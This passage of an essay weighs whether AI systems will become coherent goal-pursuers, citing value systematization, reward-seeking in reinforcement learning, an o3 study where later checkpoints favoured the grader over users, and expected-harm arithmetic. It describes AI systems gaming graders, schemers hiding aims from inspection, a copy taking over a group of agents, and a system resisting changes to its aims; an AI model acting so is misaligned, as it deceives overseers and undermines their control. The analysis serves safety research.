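An agent that is incoherent today may become coherent later. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes one way this could happen. A system would learn to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader value, as people do when they reduce many moral intuitions to the single aim of maximising welfare. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might merge them into a desire for power over the world. One that values human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might end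 up with benevolence towards all agents.

Both systems could behave well beforehand. Ngo expects early systems to avoid extreme misbehaviour because it would conflict with many of their values at once. A system might change only when it meets a new situation, just as a politician who promises to govern well may not think seriously about what to do with power until after winning the election. The politician has not lied, and no interview before the election could have revealed a decision the politician had not yet made. An AI system in this position would pass an inspection of its aims without deceiving anyone, then form different aims when it was already powerful.

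Training may favour AI systems with a single aim. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A trick that works on one task earns reward only there, while the habit of working out what the scorer rewards earns it on every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives this as one reason why training might produce a system with one goal across all contexts. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety makes such reasoning dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at first.

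A real model showed a similar trend in a study published in July 2026 by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it tried to satisfy. Later versions tended more towards satisfying the grader. This is evidence that one model developed an increasingly consistent aim, but it does not show that the aim extends beyond getting a good grade.

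The goal of getting a good grade could be unstable, because a deployed system may have no grader. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, some copy might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance, and pass it to others through shared memory or continued training. Variation between runs would make this more likely. If each of 50,000 copies independently has a 0.01% chance of forming such a goal, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. An incoherent group of agents could in this way produce a coherent agent that takes over the group.

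The evidence from models' choices is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. This trend was clear when the models chose between questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. When the models chose between work tasks, it nearly disappeared once the researchers left out models that strongly favoured one position in the list. Many of the preferences also had no obvious cause in training, which matters more for prediction. Models avoided long versions of tedious tasks, although developers often reward them for tedious work, and preferred abstract reflection to most questions that people ask. These tastes are harmless, but developers did not choose them, and might not choose the more important preferences that later models develop either.

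There are good reasons to doubt that AI systems will become very coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found that size alone may not bring coherence. Ngo thinks AI systems may simplify their values less than people do, because large networks have more room for complicated values and because a system may resist a change that its present values condemn. Values can also narrow if, for example, a system trained where money is the only resource ends up wanting money instead of resources in general. People often live with conflicting values and act on whichever feels stronger at the moment. Some writers expect AI systems to remain incoherent long after they surpass humans, because new knowledge keeps undermining the assumptions behind their goals.

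In the simple comparison, if a completely incoherent agent with accident harm of 0.2 has a 50% chance of quickly becoming fully coherent, and its new aims would have a 1% chance of being hostile, its expected harm is 0.6 (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1). That is three times the harm expected if it stayed incoherent, but still less than the 1.0 expected from an agent that was coherent from the start and had the same chance of hostile aims. The incoherent agent's expected harm exceeds 1.0 only if its new aims have more than a 1.8% chance of being hostile.

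Incoherent agents might be more dangerous, because people can study a coherent agent's aims and reject some bad ones before giving it power. But a capable schemer would hide its aims, so this advantage may be small. The period while an agent is still incoherent also gives people time to improve their tests and restrict what it can do, though they gain little if they use that time to give it more power.

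### Reliable systems or good aims?

People often talk about making AI systems reliable as if that were one task. It can mean limiting the damage from accidents, which lowers a, or making the system pursue its aims more steadily, which raises c. Starting from a half-coherent agent in the original formula, these changes have different effects:

| Change | Expected harm if h = 1% | Expected harm if h = 0.1% |
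|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Halve the harm from accidents | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Halve the chance of hostile aims | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| Raise c to 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

If the coherent agent is more dangerous, giving systems good aims should come before making them more coherent. If the incoherent agent is more dangerous, reducing accidents helps most, and making systems more coherent also helps. Backups, limited permissions and independent checks are worthwhile in either case because they reduce the harm from accidents without helping a hostile system carry out its plans.

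In the ethics statement of the hot mess study, Hägele and colleagues recommend a greater focus on preventing unpredictable accidents, in addition to defending against coherent malicious behaviour. They also call for more research on reward hacking, even though they expect inconsistent failures, because they distinguish between goals that developers trained for and goals that nobody trained for. If a system is unlikely to develop a goal of its own and pursue it consistently, its most dangerous consistent goal will be one that its developers rewarded by mistake. In their blog post, they therefore give less priority to "aligning and constraining a perfect optimizer". They still think good aims matter, and that developers should start with the aims they are rewarding.

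Critics on LessWrong think the study doesn't justify this shift. A deceiver's errors can also be scattered, so the scatter gives little reason to lower h. If h is much above 0.2%, the simple comparison favours the critics' priorities even if most everyday failures are accidents.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* criticises the study from the other side. Its author thinks most current systems have decent values and mainly need help to act on them. He or she recommends training systems on tasks where one careless act is disastrous and the crucial warning is far back in the text or appears only if the system looks for it, whereas training tasks such as software repair usually allow another try. The author concedes that "we may one day regret making them coherent enough to scheme".

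*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* likewise describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but expresses great worry about future ones. If this is right, h is low for today's systems and may be much higher for their successors. It would then make sense to work on preventing accidents in current systems and on the aims of their successors.

Ajayi and colleagues hold that people can trust an agent only if its values are reasonable and its choices in one case help predict its choices in another. They suggest that their test of coherence could eventually be used as a training signal. But Jhaveri and colleagues note that consistency training can reinforce harmful traits as well as good ones. A developer therefore needs some assurance about a system's aims before training it this way, which is hard to get while the system's answers still contradict one another.

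Systems do better on long tasks when they respond steadily to setbacks, and agents that work together need to predict one another. Jhaveri and colleagues expect both pressures to make models more coherent, whether or not anyone decides that they should be. Developers can still work on preventing accidents after models become more coherent, but a coherent system with hostile aims would have a reason to resist any attempt to change those aims.
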